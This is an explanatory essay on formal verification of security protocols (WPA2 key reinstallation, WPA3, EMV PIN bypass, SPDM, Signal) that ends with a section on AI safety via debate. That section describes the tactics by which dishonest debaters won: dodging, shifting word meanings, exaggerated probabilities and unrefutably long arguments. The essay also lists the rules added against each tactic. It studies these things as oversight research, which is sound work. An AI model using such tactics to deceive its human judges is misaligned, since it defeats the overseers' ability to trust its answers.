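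### Complexity, missing goals or unstated assumptions

The main flaws compare as follows:

| Flaw | Assumption that failed | Needs several modes? | Did the standard state the goal? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO: mistaken role | A message fits only one place in the protocol | No | Only as "authentication" | Tag each component |
| ISO: server as user | A trusted server has no other role | No | Only as "authentication" | Forbid the second role |
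| TLS: triple handshake | Matching check values mean the same connection | Yes | Partly | Hash the handshake into the master secret |
| TLS: state machines | Messages from other modes won't arrive | Yes | Yes, but not the combined message order | Reject wrong orders |
| TLS 1.3 draft: client signature | The signed hash identifies one connection | Yes | Yes | Add the Finished messages to the hash |
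| 5G: wrong bill | Replies match requests | No | Partly | Add an identifier, or state the assumption |
| 5G: tracking | Error replies reveal nothing useful | No | Only against eavesdroppers | Redesign |

Any attack can be traced to a failed assumption in hindsight, so finding one in every row explains less than it seems to. Considering what would have prevented each flaw is a better test.

Complexity, in the sense of interacting modes, best explains the three TLS flaws, since fewer modes would have prevented all of them. The draft of TLS 1.3 is the clearest case, because Cremers and colleagues had a proof for the protocol without the extra feature and an attack on the protocol with it. Complexity is a poor explanation for the flaw in the two-message ISO login. The missing goal there was a precise definition of authentication, and anyone who tried to prove that the protocol met one would have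 found the flaw. A missing goal also best explains the tracking attack, since 3GPP kept a weakness that was already public. The flaws involving the ISO server and the 5G bill are best explained by assumptions that the designers probably took for granted and that a simpler protocol could also have relied on.

Most of the repairs made messages longer or added a check. Only the ban on servers acting as users removed a possibility, and that required adding a sentence to the standard. Researchers chose which flaws to publish, so these seven can't show how common each cause is, but cutting options would have left more than half of them in place.

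Complexity also made protocols harder to check. Earlier analysts of TLS and mobile logins simplified their models to make them manageable, and in doing so removed the features that the attacks depended on. Modelling the ISO protocols took two weeks, while for 5G AKA, guiding the proofs alone took several months. This supports Saltzer and Schroeder's original argument that small designs are easier to inspect. However, the ISO protocols were always small enough to inspect, and they still went through years of revision with known weaknesses.

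## Wi-Fi security and the limits of a proof (2017–2026)

He, Sundararajan and colleagues (2005), in *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*, proved the correctness of the protocol behind WPA2, which most Wi-Fi networks went on to use. Vanhoef (2017), in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, recalls a question at a thesis defence in July 2016 about whether WPA2 was really secure. It seemed to be, because it had a proof and had gone 14 years without an attack other than password guessing. In 2017, twelve years after the proof, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack that exposes WPA2 traffic without revealing the password or the key.

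### What the 2005 proof covered

The central part of WPA2 is a four-message handshake between an access point A and a client B, such as a laptop. Both already hold a master key P, which in a home network comes from the Wi-Fi password. They derive a session key K from P and two nonces. In the messages below, r is a counter, G is a group key for broadcasts, and MAC(K) is a code computed with K over the rest of the message.

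(1) A → B : r, Na

(2) B → A : r, Nb, MAC(K)

(3) A → B : r+1, E(K : G), MAC(K)

(4) B → A : r+1, MAC(K)

After message 3, B installs K, which means that B starts encrypting data with it. A installs K after message 4.

He and colleagues proved separate results for this handshake, for the exchange that renews G, and for the TLS login that some networks run first. They then showed that the three parts don't undermine each other when they run together. The properties they proved include the secrecy of the session keys and the authentication of the two parties. They wrote in the abstract that the proof holds for "a variety of failure recovery strategies", which a reader could easily have taken to include the handling of lost messages.

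### Installing the same key twice

WPA2 encrypts a packet by generating a stream of random-looking bits from K and a packet number. It combines this stream with the data by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The packet number starts at a fixed value when a device installs K and rises by one with each packet, so every packet should get a different stream.

Suppose two packets get the same stream, 0110. The packet 1100 becomes 1010, and the packet 0101 becomes 0011. An eavesdropper who knows the first packet can combine it with its encrypted form to recover 0110, and then read the second packet without knowing K.

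Radio messages often get lost, so A sends message 3 again if message 4 doesn't arrive. The standard allowed B to accept the repeated message and install K again, which reset the packet number. An attacker who stops message 4 from reaching A can therefore make B reuse packet numbers. The attacker can then decrypt packets, replay old ones and, with two of the three available encryption methods, forge new ones. The flaw is in the standard's design, and *Release the Kraken* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2018) points out that some variant of the attack worked against every implementation of WPA2.

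The 2005 theorem is still true. The attacker doesn't learn K, and A and B agree on it. The encryption method also had a security proof, but any such proof has to assume that packet numbers don't repeat under the same key. The handshake proof didn't cover packet numbers. The flaw was in the step between the handshake and encryption, where B starts using the key. A security theorem, like the later theorems about AI debate, shows that a system meets its goal if it behaves like the model.

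Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, identify three simplifications in the 2005 model, any one of which would have hidden the attack. The model left out the properties of the encryption layer. It treated each exchange as a sequence of steps with no return to an earlier one. The only counter it included was the one for the group key, and it assumed that this counter always rises. That assumption is false for some devices that follow the standard, so a condition of the theorem doesn't hold for them.

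### Repairing WPA2 with and without a model

Vanhoef and Piessens suggested a repair in 2017 and argued for it informally. The IEEE, the engineering association that maintains the Wi-Fi standard, adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both.

One of the new attacks uses a power-saving mode. A client that wakes up receives the current group key from the access point, which gives it a second way to install a group key besides the ordinary handshake. An attacker could combine messages from both so that a client installed a new group key and then reinstalled the old one. Vanhoef and Piessens also found that two other handshakes allowed key reinstallation, one for connecting quickly and one for direct links between devices. They concluded that the problem was harder to fix than they had expected and that a formal model of the standard would help.

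Cremers and colleagues built such a model in Tamarin. It has seven kinds of state machine, covering the handshake, the renewal of group keys and the power-saving mode, and it lets devices repeat messages and renew keys any number of times. Tamarin's usual assumption of perfect encryption would have hidden the attack again, so they added a rule that gives the attacker the key as soon as two different messages use the same key and packet number. Real attackers usually gain less, so a proof that holds under this rule covers them too.

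| | 2005 proof | 2020 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Order of messages | One fixed sequence | Repeats, timeouts and new handshakes |
| Packet numbers | Left out | Included, and reuse reveals the key |
| Power-saving mode | Left out | Included |
| Result for the session key | Secret | Secret only with a repair |

Without repairs, the model reproduces the 2017 attack. After adding two repairs to the model, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake achieves injective agreement, the strictest of Lowe's levels of authentication. The first repair forbids a client from resetting the packet number of a key that is already installed, and the second makes a client delete its group key before going to sleep. The proof needed about 70 lemmas, and Tamarin proved nearly all of them automatically in around two hours. It spent most of that time on two lemmas stating that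 devices never reuse packet numbers when they encrypt.

Cremers and colleagues suspect that nobody had done this earlier because WPA2 shares counters among several mechanisms that interact in unpredictable ways. If so, complexity delayed the discovery of the flaw by making WPA2 hard to model realistically. It is less clear that complexity caused the flaw, since any radio protocol has to resend lost messages and the main repair adds a check without removing any option. The power-saving attack is better evidence that complexity causes flaws, because it relies on an extra feature that seems unrelated to security.

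The 2020 proof assumes that one connection never runs a handshake and a group-key renewal at the same time. It neither finds nor rules out one kind of group-key reinstallation, which would let an attacker replay broadcasts to a client. It also covers only the design. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw called Kr00k that made them keep sending data after a client had disconnected. The standard doesn't allow this, so no analysis of the standard could have found the flaw.

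### Two descriptions of WPA3

WPA3, introduced in 2018, requires home networks to use a key exchange called SAE, which prevents an attacker from testing password guesses offline against a recorded login. Vanhoef and Eyal Ronen soon found a set of flaws in it, which they named Dragonblood. *What a Mesh* (Metere, Lilli and colleagues, 2026) lists among them ways to exhaust a device's memory and side channels, in which a device leaks secrets through signs such as how long a calculation takes. Several implementations also accepted their own messages when these were sent back to them, a fault that vendors were still patching in 2019.

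In SAE, A and B turn their shared password into a secret number g. A picks two random numbers, rA and mA, and sends sA = rA + mA and EA = g^(−mA). B does the same with rB and mB. All powers are calculated in a group where it is hard to work backwards to the exponent. A then computes the key

(g^sB × EB)^rA = (g^(rB + mB) × g^(−mB))^rA = g^(rA·rB)

and B arrives at the same key. In a second round, each side proves that it has the key by sending a code computed from the key and both opening messages.

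The two sides follow identical rules, because two devices in a mesh network may contact each other at the same moment. Nothing in an opening message shows who sent it. If an attacker returns A's own opening message, A computes g^(rA·rA). Both opening messages are now the same, so the code that A sends is also the code A expects to receive. The attacker returns that code too, and A accepts a partner that isn't there. The attacker doesn't need the password. The attack works because A treats any message it receives as coming from another device. The ISO login had a similar flaw, since B's reply could pass for an opening message.

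The fix is for a device to reject any message that repeats the device's own values. A 2015 internet specification of the same exchange included this check. Metere and colleagues infer that the check disappeared when the IEEE added SAE to the Wi-Fi standard in 2016, and that somebody later put it back incorrectly and in the wrong place. The standard describes SAE twice, first as an exchange of messages and then as a state machine inside one device. Only the second description contained the check, and programmers may treat that description as optional. The 2020 edition included repairs for Dragonblood but still had this fault.

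Metere and colleagues modelled the two descriptions separately, using ProVerif for the messages and ASMETA, a set of tools for analysing state machines, for the device. Each model revealed faults that the other did not. The reflected message breaks authentication but leaves the state machine running normally. A faulty opening message, by contrast, could leave the state machine stuck, because the standard didn't specify how to handle the error. The standard also allowed only one unfinished login per partner, so a stuck login stopped the real partner from connecting. That limit is sensible on its own, and Metere and colleagues proved that the design obeys it. The ProVerif model would not have revealed the problem because it didn't cover whether the service stays available.

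The two descriptions also contradicted each other. The 2020 edition let a device ask its partner to use a particular password out of several. The first description allowed two devices to ask for different passwords, in which case the login would fail without a shared key, but the second description prohibited this. Either way, both devices would be acting legitimately, and they could retry and fail forever. In this case the IEEE did remove an option, and mesh devices may no longer request a password this way.

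Comparing the models also exposed a false alarm. In the message model, an attacker seemed able to downgrade the choice of password, but the state machine blocks one of the messages the attack would need. Metere and colleagues still wanted the message description corrected, since a programmer might follow only that description.

The IEEE accepted 19 of the 25 proposed changes. The working group acknowledged that the other six addressed real issues but considered those issues too unlikely to justify a change. Some of the 19 correct wording rather than security flaws. One deletes the word "random" from the description of a procedure that isn't random, and another corrects the name of an event. The analysis has gaps. It replaces a counter with a random number because ProVerif couldn't handle the counter, and it excludes offline password guessing by assumption, although preventing such guessing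 is a main purpose of WPA3.

### From the model to the code

Even a complete and correct model only describes what programs should do. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (Arquint, Kishor and colleagues, 2025) lists ways code can depart from the model, such as skipping a protocol step, ignoring an error, or missing a length check, as in Heartbleed. Code unrelated to the protocol can also break it, for example by writing a key to a log file. Proving only the protocol code correct would miss this, but proving all the code correct by hand is too much work for a large program.

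The Diodon method splits a program into a small core that runs the protocol and an application that contains everything else. A person annotates the core's code, and a program verifier checks that the core sends only messages that a proved Tamarin model allows. Automatic tools trace where secrets can flow in the application, checking that no secret affects anything it sends or prints and that it uses the core as the core's proof requires. An attacker could have produced any output that doesn't depend on a secret, so the application's output gives the attacker nothing new.

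Arquint and colleagues applied this to an Amazon program of over 100,000 lines for managing remote computers. The core was about 1% of the code and took less than three person-months to verify. They proved that the program's encrypted sessions have secret keys and achieve injective agreement.

This is a practical argument for economy of mechanism, because only a small part of a large program needs human attention. However, the method works only when programmers have kept the protocol separate from the rest of the code. The proof also assumes that several analysis tools are correct and that the program has no data races, in which two parts access the same memory at once without coordination and at least one of them changes it.

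### Errors in the tools

Symbolic Software's *Verifpal 1.4*, published in September 2026, describes an audit of Verifpal, the company's automatic protocol analyser. The audit began with seven known problems: three false reports of attacks, three missed attacks and one correct but misleading verdict.

Most of the false reports came from combining events that cannot happen together. In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret number encrypted with a key that depends on Bob's public value. An attacker can learn the number by replacing that value, but then Bob can't decrypt Alice's message. If the value is left alone, Bob can decrypt the message, but the attacker learns nothing. The attack Verifpal reported used the number from the first case against Bob in the second. Tamarin proved the protocol secure against this attack.

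One of the missed attacks was on Pi_Toy, a protocol from a 2007 paper. It is almost identical to Dolev and Yao's double-wrapped exchange, with public keys in place of names. The attacker again wraps a complete message inside another, which produces a message five layers deep. Honest participants' messages have at most three layers, and Verifpal's search stopped before reaching five. ProVerif and the corrected Verifpal both find the attack.

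Missed attacks are more dangerous than false reports because they leave no attack trace to check. The two are also hard to fix independently. Symbolic Software found that an early version of one correction for false reports made Verifpal miss four real attacks, and that another made it wrongly disregard a forgery made with a leaked key. The company's test suite caught the second mistake.

These errors are a reason to check important results with a second tool. They don't show that Tamarin or ProVerif has similar errors, though Delaune did report a soundness problem in Tamarin's treatment of exclusive-or. A second tool helps only with errors in the tools, because two tools can both analyze the same incomplete model correctly and miss the same attack.

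Experienced users seem to worry most about the model. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*, surveyed 16 people who had worked with Tamarin, ProVerif or similar tools. On average, they rated their confidence that their models matched the real protocols at about 3.6 out of 5. These were the main reasons they gave for doubt:

| What limits confidence | Users (of 16) |
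|---|---|
| No systematic way to check the model against the protocol | 8 |
| Difficulty modelling complex protocols or those with stored state | 8 |
| No way to compare the model with the implementation | 7 |
| The assumption of perfect cryptography | 6 |
| Doubts about whether the attacker model is realistic | 3 |

WPA2 had problems of the first, second and fourth kinds. When a proof fails without producing an attack, 11 of the 16 respondents to Islam and colleagues' survey simplify the model to find the cause. This is a sensible way to debug, but it could hide a real attack if they never restore the details they removed. The sample is small, and about one in six of those invited completed the survey, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

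### How much a proof narrows the search

A proof with gaps still limits where faults can be. The 2017 attack exposed data without revealing K, as one would expect if the 2005 theorem was correct. Kr00k was a flaw in the chips, not in the standard. The 2020 model also helped people choose a repair by showing which changes were enough to protect the keys. Informal reasoning had produced two inadequate repairs.

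The benefit of a proof depends on how much it leaves out and on whether anyone checks those parts. In 2016 the proof was a reason to believe that WPA2 as a whole was secure, although it covered only part of the protocol. Vanhoef and Piessens remark that the attack is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out. The 2016 edition of the standard had a diagram of the client's states, with an arrow leading from the finished handshake back to an earlier step whenever message 3 arrived again. Comparing the diagram with the proof's straight-line model would have shown that the proof didn't cover this return to an earlier step.

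## Protocols with many modes under formal analysis (2017–2026)

Anyone modelling WPA2 has to decide whether to include lost messages and sleeping devices. Modelling larger standards involves many more such decisions, because they offer dozens of ways to do the same job. Since 2017, researchers have modelled several of these protocols with most or all of their modes. They found serious flaws in some, but at least one very complex protocol met its goals.

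### Forty ways to pay by card

EMV is the standard for chip card payments in shops, and by 2020 over 9 billion cards used it. Its specification is more than 2,000 pages long. In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) modelled EMV in Tamarin, which took over six months of full-time work. Where the specification was unclear, they compared it with records of more than 30 real payments.

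A payment involves a card, a shop's terminal and the bank that issued the card. The card and the bank share a secret key that the terminal doesn't have. The card first proves to the terminal that it is genuine, in one of three ways. Under static authentication (SDA), it shows the bank's signature on fixed data, which anyone can copy. Under dynamic authentication (DDA), it signs a new number from the terminal. Under combined authentication (CDA), it also signs the details of the payment. The terminal then checks the customer, for instance by PIN or paper signature, or by relying on a phone's fingerprint reader. Finally, the terminal either accepts the payment offline or asks the bank.

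Basin and colleagues combined these options into 40 configurations, of which 32 turned out to describe a possible payment. They checked three main goals. The bank must never decline a payment that the terminal has accepted. The terminal must agree on the payment's details with the card, and with the bank if the bank took part. The bank must agree on those details with the card and the terminal. The last two goals are forms of injective agreement.

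| Type of payment | Usable configurations | Met all three goals |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, SDA | 5 | 0 |
| Contact, DDA | 7 | 0 |
| Contact, CDA | 7 | 3 |
| Mastercard contactless, SDA | 3 | 1 |
| Mastercard contactless, DDA | 3 | 1 |
| Mastercard contactless, CDA | 3 | 3 |
| Visa contactless | 4 | 1 |

Only 9 of the 32 configurations passed. Excluding Visa's contactless protocol, CDA passed in 6 of 10 configurations, while the two simpler methods together passed in 2 of 18. CDA does better because its signature covers more data.

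The most serious flaw was in Visa's contactless protocol. For a large payment, the card sends the terminal an instruction on how to check the customer, but no signature or authentication code protects it. A thief with a stolen card can therefore alter the instruction on its way to the terminal and pay without the PIN. Basin and colleagues confirmed this in real shops with their own cards, including a payment of about $190. In Mastercard's protocol, the card authenticates the equivalent information, so altering it makes the payment fail.

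Another flaw affects offline payments. The card produces a code that proves the payment is genuine, but only the bank can check it. In many configurations, the terminal would accept a false code, and the bank would reject it only after the thief had left with the goods. Basin and colleagues didn't try this, because it would have defrauded a shop.

Mastercard's contactless protocol had nine usable configurations and passed in five, while Visa's had four and passed in one, so the number of options doesn't explain why Visa did worse. However, the preferred repair would reduce the options in practice, because every terminal would ask the card for a signature and send every payment to the bank. Visa's protocol already allowed large payments to be made securely this way, but none of the more than ten terminals that Basin and colleagues tested did so. They proved that the repair meets all three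 goals, and shops could install it as a software update without replacing any cards.

Earlier models were too simple to reveal some of these problems. In 2010 Murdoch and colleagues found that the card's reply to a PIN check was not authenticated, and criminals in France and Belgium probably used this flaw to steal about €600,000. A later ProVerif study reduced over 700 pages of the specification to 370 lines and missed the attack because the terminal in its model always chose the same kind of PIN check. Other models merged the terminal and the bank, so the terminal had the bank's secret key and could have recognised a false code.

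The 2020 model has gaps too. It assumes that the card's code covers everything the general specification lists, but Visa's version covered less, which allowed a different PIN bypass. The model also treats contact and contactless payments separately. *SoK: Attacks on Modern Card Payments* (2025), a review of contactless attacks, cites another attack that bypasses the PIN on non-Visa cards by using them for Visa transactions. A weak protocol can therefore endanger cards meant to use a stronger one, much as Legacy pairing endangers Bluetooth devices that accept only the Secure mode.

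### An attack between two modes of SPDM

Hardware components, such as the processors and network cards in a server, can use SPDM to authenticate each other and agree on keys. DMTF, an industry group whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, maintains the standard. Cremers, Dax and Naska studied version 1.2 in *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023) and noted that it takes requirements and design ideas from TLS 1.3. Their analysis didn't cover how all the modes interact.

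The same researchers added those interactions in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2025) and found a cross-protocol attack using Tamarin. In one of SPDM's modes, two devices already share a key, and each should accept the other only if it has that key. The attack uses the interaction with another mode to defeat this check completely, and it requires only control of the network. It worked on SPDM's reference implementation. DMTF registered the flaw with a severity of 9 out of 10.

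This case fits the complexity thesis best of those here, because the flaw came from a combination of modes and analysing each mode alone could not have revealed it. But the repair kept the modes, and Cremers, Dax and Naska proved that the repaired protocol meets its goals and that no cross-protocol attacks remain among the main modes. DMTF adopted the repair in both the standard and the reference implementation.

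### Signal's Double Ratchet

The Double Ratchet encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, which together have billions of users. It constantly changes the keys on a phone to limit the damage if someone steals them. In outline, the phone stores a secret C and uses two one-way functions, F and G. For each message, it computes the key G(C) and then replaces C with F(C). Someone who steals the current C can compute later keys in this chain, but not earlier ones, because nobody can run F backwards. This protection of past messages is called forward secrecy. When the other person replies, the two phones mix a new secret into C, so a thief who has only the old C can't compute the new keys. This recovery is called post-compromise security.

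Messages that arrive out of order complicate the scheme. If message 5 arrives before messages 3 and 4, the phone has to advance C and store the keys for the two missing messages. The secrecy of those messages then depends on how long the phone keeps the keys and who can access them.

Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026), in *Automated formal analysis of Signal’s Double Ratchet*, were the first to analyse the protocol formally with all its features, including messages out of order. They allowed for every possible theft of keys and found three attacks that weakened or broke forward secrecy. As far as they know, these were the first such attacks found. They confirmed two in the main implementation, and the third was in the specification. Signal's developers fixed all three. Cheval and colleagues also proved post-compromise security, and they regard the protocol as highly secure overall. They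 obtained only partial results for two extensions, message header encryption and Signal's quantum-resistant initial key exchange.

The Double Ratchet's post-compromise security doesn't automatically extend to the app around it. One conversation may combine several ratchets, which a separate layer of the app manages. Researchers had already shown that this layer let an attacker with a complete copy of a phone's keys keep access to Signal conversations. *Automated Side-Channel Analysis of Cryptographic Protocol Implementations* (2025) extracts a model from WhatsApp's program and finds the same problem. WhatsApp had adopted none of the remedies proposed for Signal. Forward secrecy did hold in the model for two people who start a session and exchange messages.

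Even recent models leave parts out. *From Specs to Apps* (2026) covers both versions of Signal's initial key exchange, the ratchet, and the Sealed Sender feature. It gains this breadth by not re-proving the ratchet's forward secrecy, the property that Cheval and colleagues found broken. Two models of "Signal" can therefore both pass verification without covering the same features or properties.

### WireGuard and DNP3

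*Detecting the Misuse of Secrets* (Milner, 2018) analyses both WireGuard and DNP3 Secure Authentication in Tamarin. WireGuard does much the same job as IPsec, but its designers kept it small, and it connects two machines with a two-message handshake. DNP3 Secure Authentication, which protects the commands that utilities send to their power grids, consists of several sub-protocols that depend on one another for keys, and its participants must keep information from one run to the next. In the thesis's appendix, each version of the WireGuard model takes up three or four pages and the DNP3 model about eleven.

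Milner proved several strong security properties for WireGuard. No earlier attempt at a full formal analysis of DNP3, which Milner called "extremely complex", had succeeded. To analyse it, Milner first had to improve how the Tamarin prover handles protocols that store information between runs. Tamarin then verified DNP3's security properties automatically.

DNP3 is therefore a complex design that passed formal analysis. Milner chose it partly for its complexity and analysed the whole protocol rather than a simplified core. The result still depends on the usual assumption of perfect cryptography and on how Milner formalised the goals. Analysis of a more detailed model might find a flaw, as happened with SPDM. But the result rules out the strongest version of the complexity thesis, that a sufficiently complex protocol will always have a design flaw that formal analysis can find.

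Apple's iMessage protocol, PQ3, is another example. It adds protection against quantum computers to a ratchet like Signal's, so it has more parts than Signal's. In *A Formal Analysis of the iMessage PQ3 Messaging Protocol*, Basin, Linker and Sasse stated its goals in detail and gave machine-checked proofs in Tamarin. Apple publishes their report on its security website. Companies have a reason to publish favourable analyses of their own products, which is one of several reasons to be careful about counting successes.

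### Why nobody can compute a success rate

The protocols above are not a random sample. EMV had a twenty-year history of attacks, Signal's protocol has billions of users, and SPDM had the backing of most large hardware companies. Researchers also have more reason to publish attacks than proofs. Suppose they analyse 100 protocols, find attacks on 20 and prove the other 80 secure. If they publish 90% of the attacks and 30% of the proofs, the literature will contain 18 attacks and 24 proofs, a failure rate of 43% when the true rate is 20%.

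This bias could make complex protocols look either worse or better than simple ones. A proof about SPDM is more publishable than one about a two-message login. Suppose 20% of protocols of each kind are flawed, and researchers publish 90% of the attacks on each. If they publish 60% of the proofs about complex protocols but only 10% of those about simple ones, 27% of the complex protocols in the literature will have flaws, compared with 69% of the simple ones. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Analyses that never finish are also likely to go unpublished, and they are probably more often about complex protocols.

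Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, systematically reviewed studies from January 2022 to April 2025 that used ProVerif or Tamarin. They found 454 papers and selected 53 that included a model and described the security properties. Because they wanted to classify security properties, they recorded each paper's title, year, properties, tool and model, but not whether the properties held or how large the protocol was. Their data therefore give no success rate and no comparison between simple and complex protocols.

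Anyone recording the outcomes of the 53 papers would also need to record whether each paper examines an existing standard, such as the FIDO login protocol, or presents the authors' own design, such as a login scheme for medical devices. Designers who find a flaw in their own protocol can repair it before publication, so their papers will nearly always report success. The overall success rate would therefore depend heavily on how many papers of each kind the sample contained.

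A pass also means different things in different papers, and a protocol may have no reported flaws because nobody checked the property it lacks. Tudorache and colleagues list 17 papers that checked forward secrecy and only two that checked post-compromise security. They place 25 papers under authentication in general but no more than five under any one of Lowe's four levels of it.

The EMV study avoids part of this problem. Basin and colleagues built the 40 configurations by combining options, checked the same goals in each, and published every result. So 9 out of 32 is a real success rate, though only for the configurations of one standard. To get a similar figure for protocols in general, researchers would have to choose a sample before knowing the results and report the analyses they couldn't finish.

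### What a proof costs

Complex protocols take much more work to prove secure. Cosler, Cremers and colleagues (2026) report in *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* that the WPA2 analysis took 12 person-months, the first SPDM analysis took six or seven, and the second took another three or four even though it built on the first. Much of this time went into finding a strategy that would let Tamarin finish.

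At each point in a proof, Tamarin can usually take several steps. It ranks them and takes the first, without going back to try the others. If a poor ranking sends it into an endless search, the user has to find where it went wrong and write a better ranking for that protocol.

Cosler and colleagues built a program that tries alternative proof steps, using a neural network to estimate which ones are promising. The network learns from parts of proofs the program has already completed. The design follows AlphaZero, the system that taught itself chess and Go. They tested the program on published models after removing the rankings that experts had written but keeping the helpful lemmas. This table shows how many lemmas each method proved in their runs.

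| Model | Lemmas | Tamarin's standard rankings | Experts' rankings | Learned search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireGuard | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5G AKA | 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| 5G handover (Xn) | 20 | 3 | 20 | 9 |
| SPDM | 49 | 43 | 48 | 37 |
| WPA2 | 85 | 43 | 75 | 73 |

The experts' rankings fall short of the total in some rows, probably because Tamarin has changed since the original studies or the computer was too slow.

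WireGuard needed no special ranking, while every larger model did. But the number of lemmas is a poor guide to difficulty. A model of another 5G handover protocol, which passes a phone between 4G and 5G networks, has eight lemmas, the same number as WireGuard's, but the standard rankings proved only three of them. The learned search proved all eight in about three minutes. For the lemmas that both methods proved, its proofs averaged 17 steps, compared with more than 9,500 for the standard rankings.

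On WPA2, the learned search nearly matched the experts' rankings in about 13 hours, which suggests that much of this work can be automated. On SPDM, it did worse than Tamarin's standard rankings, partly because exploring a single point in the proof took up to 90 minutes. It also proved only 7 of SPDM's 18 lemmas stating that some event is possible, such as a successful normal login. These lemmas matter because a model in which nobody can log in will satisfy most security goals.

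The experiment also left out the work of reading the standard, building the model and choosing the lemmas. For EMV, the specification and model alone took more than six months. Analysis is still difficult when the model comes from a program instead of a standard. The model extracted from WhatsApp had about 2,600 lines even after simplification, and neither Tamarin nor ProVerif could finish analysing the whole model. For the part that manages sessions and the ratchet, ProVerif found the failure of post-compromise security automatically, but Tamarin needed a person to choose 303 proof steps. Experience with post-compromise security is rare. When Islam and colleagues asked 13 users how well ProVerif supports it, seven weren't sure.

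Complex protocols are harder to analyze, so a flaw can remain in one for longer, as with WPA2, even if the protocol began with no more flaws than a simple one. Better proof search would reduce this disadvantage because analysts could include more features in their models.

Designers can also make a protocol easier to analyse. After discussions with Milner, WireGuard's developers simplified part of their already small protocol with no loss of security, which made the formal analysis much easier. The Noise framework, which WireGuard and other protocols use, adopted the same change.

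## AI debate and arguments too complex to refute (2018–2024)

AI debate has developed much like a security protocol. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defined a game with fixed rules and proved a theorem about it. Researchers then ran trials with human players, found ways to win by lying, and added rules to block those tactics. They found no rule that handles arguments so complex that an honest opponent cannot find the mistake.

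### The game and its theorem

The game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

The debate is a way of training the systems. Afterwards a system can simply give its answer from step 2.

In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge sees only the one line of argument on which both debaters rest their case, not a full comparison of the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments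 can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

Their theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. If a single debater proposes solutions and the judge checks them, the judge can decide problems in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be restated as a question about a game between two debaters, Alice and Bob. The question is whether Alice can make a statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge's final check succeeds. If the answer is yes, Alice can always win, and otherwise Bob can.

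Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to divide her count between the two halves of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks that half for the next round.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
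| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four splits, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. A range of about a trillion numbers would need 40 splits. But each time, Bob has to know which half has the wrong count, which means counting its primes, and for very large ranges no computer could do that. The theorem doesn't account for this work because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

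"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment without people. A program shown six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance.

### Trials with human debaters

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran trials at OpenAI, which they describe in *Writeup* (2020). Two people who understood a tricky physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. One problem was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to be right over 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever the dishonest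 debater found a reliable way to win, the team designed a rule against it and tried again.

In the early, free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points. The debates didn't work reliably even when bright, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. So the team made each debater state a few short claims that the other could object to. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

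With this rule, ambiguity became a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg containing air, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement increases, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument being challenged, and the honest debater had too little space to explain the switch.

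The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a given statement. The copy isn't told which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it can't adapt its answer. If it says "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the conclusion about the water. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. For debaters with unlimited computing power, this rule extends the theorem from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponentially long.

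Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list the problems they had found by then and the rule that answered each:

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| A debater dodges questions | Narrow each round to one disputed claim |
| True claims give a misleading impression together | Let debaters dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| It is unclear what counts as true | Ask the judge which of two answers is better |
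| A phrase changes its meaning | Cross-examination |
| A debater returns to the same question forever | Charge part of the score for choosing the next topic |
| Exaggerated probabilities win | Score how accurate the probabilities are |
| The truth of one claim depends on another | Answer later questions on the assumption that earlier answers are right |
| Nobody can locate the error in a long argument | None |

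Exaggeration helped liars win because of how the judge chose winners. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the liar says 99.99%, then 98 times out of 100 the liar looks better than an honest debater who says 98%.

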